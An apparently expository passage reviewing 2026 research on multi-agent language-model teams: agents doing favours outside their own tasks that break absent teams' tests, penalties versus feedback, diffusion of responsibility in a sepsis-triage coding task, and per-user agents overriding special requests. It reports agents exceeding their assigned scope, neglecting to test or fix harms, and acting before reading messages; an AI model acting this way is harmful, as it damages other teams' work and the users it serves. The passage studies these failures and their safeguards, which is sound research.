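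The researchers also tried written rules on one GPT model. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer cut the favour rate only from 86% to 61%, because owners still saw the requests in a shared channel and acted on them. The harm rate stayed at about 44%. Telling agents to make only the changes their own task needed eliminated favours, but no requester finished its task. In a separate test with the reviewer available throughout, there were no favours and requesters succeeded in 93% of tasks.

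### Feedback on downstream effects

A further experiment used only trap tasks and compared a penalty with two kinds of feedback that took away no points. Under the penalty, both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and they saw how many had failed. Raw feedback listed the failed tests, the error messages and the files responsible. Causal feedback also identified the item in the file that had caused the failure.

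Each condition had 200 tasks. The numbers of harmful favours below follow from the published percentages:

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours | Requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 70.5% |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 83.0% |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 83.5% |

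The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, mostly by making favours safer. If it had only made them rarer, about 62 of the remaining 141 would have done harm. But an agent can also avoid a penalty by not helping, just as penalties in planning models can make robots avoid a corridor altogether. In one task, the owner made a safe, narrow change when there was no penalty, but endorsed the same proposal without making the edit when there was one.

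Feedback gave agents no such reason to hold back, and it showed them what to avoid next time. Causal feedback led to about as many harmful favours as the penalty, but requesters succeeded in 26 more tasks. The experiment covered one model and 20 runs per condition, so the small differences between the three treatments could be due to chance. The penalty condition also gave agents some information about failures, so it does not isolate the effect of losing points. Both methods work only after some damage has occurred. The simulation resets after every task, but a real absent team would have to repair its service.

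### Diffusion of responsibility

The agents in those experiments did too much outside their own tasks, but agents can also do too little. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tasks and found that teams could behave less ethically than a single agent running the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause.

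In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. The agents had to choose between the two goals, because a program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

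Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, with each coder writing one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its gap on another.

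The suspected cause was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. To test this, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcript of each run and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing sepsis patients, and whether any tried to fix this.

They then used a regression to estimate how much of the single agent's advantage remained when comparing runs with the same recorded behaviour. Averaged over the models, the advantage was 24.1 points. It fell to 18.4 after they accounted for testing, 16.8 after they added noticing harm, and 3.9 after they added attempts to fix it. The three behaviours accounted for 84% of the advantage. In the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant, so diffusion of responsibility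 explains much less there.

Even the 84% is an association, because Srinivasan and colleagues did not assign the behaviours. They assigned only the team structures at random, so they can attribute differences in safety to the structures. A single agent that keeps the whole problem in context might both test more and write a better program. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

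The changes to team structure provide more direct evidence. A safety lead was one coder with responsibility for the whole system and authority to edit any file. A safety document was a set of requirements for the whole system that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The average gains over the ordinary team, in percentage points, were:

| Structure | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
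| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable option. The document seems to work differently from the lead, because accounting for the three behaviours barely changed its benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Because the goals conflict, programs that caught more sepsis cases also tended to cost more.

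### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people but draw on the same resource. They built four settings:

- Researchers' agents share an overnight computing budget that cannot cover all their jobs.
- Developers' agents share one or two test machines and must get their code changes into a release before a deadline.
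- Patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. An attempt succeeds only if the patient gets a booking in time and any patient who loses a slot gets a new one.
- Personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip in which one user has a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

In each setting, they compared a coordinator, one agent that served everyone, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The first two rows below show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the last two show success rates:

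| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistants | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

A coordinator controls every action and has everyone's information. The clinic experiment partly separates these two advantages. In half the scenarios, each patient's agent received all the relevant facts in one call, and in the other half the facts were scattered over several calls. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team trailed the coordinator by 4 points when the facts came in one call and by 36 when they were scattered, so partial observability explains most of the gap. With Opus 5, the team trailed by 12 points when the facts came in one call and by 14 when they were scattered. Its agents often had the facts but booked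 the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

Messages did not always help. In the computing setting, Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the best possible value with messages and 7% without. In the clinic, they scored 69.5% with messages and 81.0% without, though the agents without messages could still read shared patient notes.

A message is also useless if the recipient acts before reading it. In 94 to 99% of completed group orders and bookings, the agent that confirmed the order either represented the user with the special request or had been sent a message about it. But the request was in that agent's context window in only 47 to 67% of cases.

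Paliskara and colleagues therefore added a guard that blocked confirmation while the agent had unread messages. They tested it by rerunning episodes in which the team had ignored the request. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns with the guard and 45.5% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. The guard works much like a shield, since it removes an action until a condition holds. Written house rules were less dependable. The rules required agents to get another assistant's approval before changing its user's items, but over 90% of the edits to another user's items that undermined a special request still came before any message from that user's assistant.

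A team lead helped when nobody was setting priorities. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, which resembles diffusion of responsibility. Adding a lead improved results at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. However, the lead's instructions were to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's were only to do its best for everyone, so the comparison mixes the effect of a lead with that of better instructions. Allowing only a lead to confirm group orders made almost no difference, because a lead can also act before reading its messages.

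### Differences from a trained Dec-POMDP team

In all three studies, as in a Dec-POMDP, each agent has its own limited information and the outcome depends on what the agents do together. A Dec-POMDP also requires a shared reward, which *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) specifies for fully cooperative language-model teams. The teams in the sepsis task come closest to this because they have common goals, but they have no rule for weighing lives against cost. The coders' limits also differ from those of a delivery robot whose sensors cannot see around a shelf, because any coder could have run the complete program but often did not.

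The agents that did favours had separate rewards, and only the penalty gave them a shared loss. The agents in *Worse Together* served users with different goals. Paliskara and colleagues scored the group's outcome, but the agents were not working towards that score.

Other researchers do train language-model teams. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) updates every agent using the team's shared return and avoids a centralised critic, which would be computationally demanding and unstable for such models. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) tests its training method partly on safety alignment. Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users, but leave this to future work.

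If the model is not trained further, a safety instruction or feedback message can influence an agent only while it remains in the agent's context window. A different model may respond differently to the same text, so a team that switches models would need new tests.
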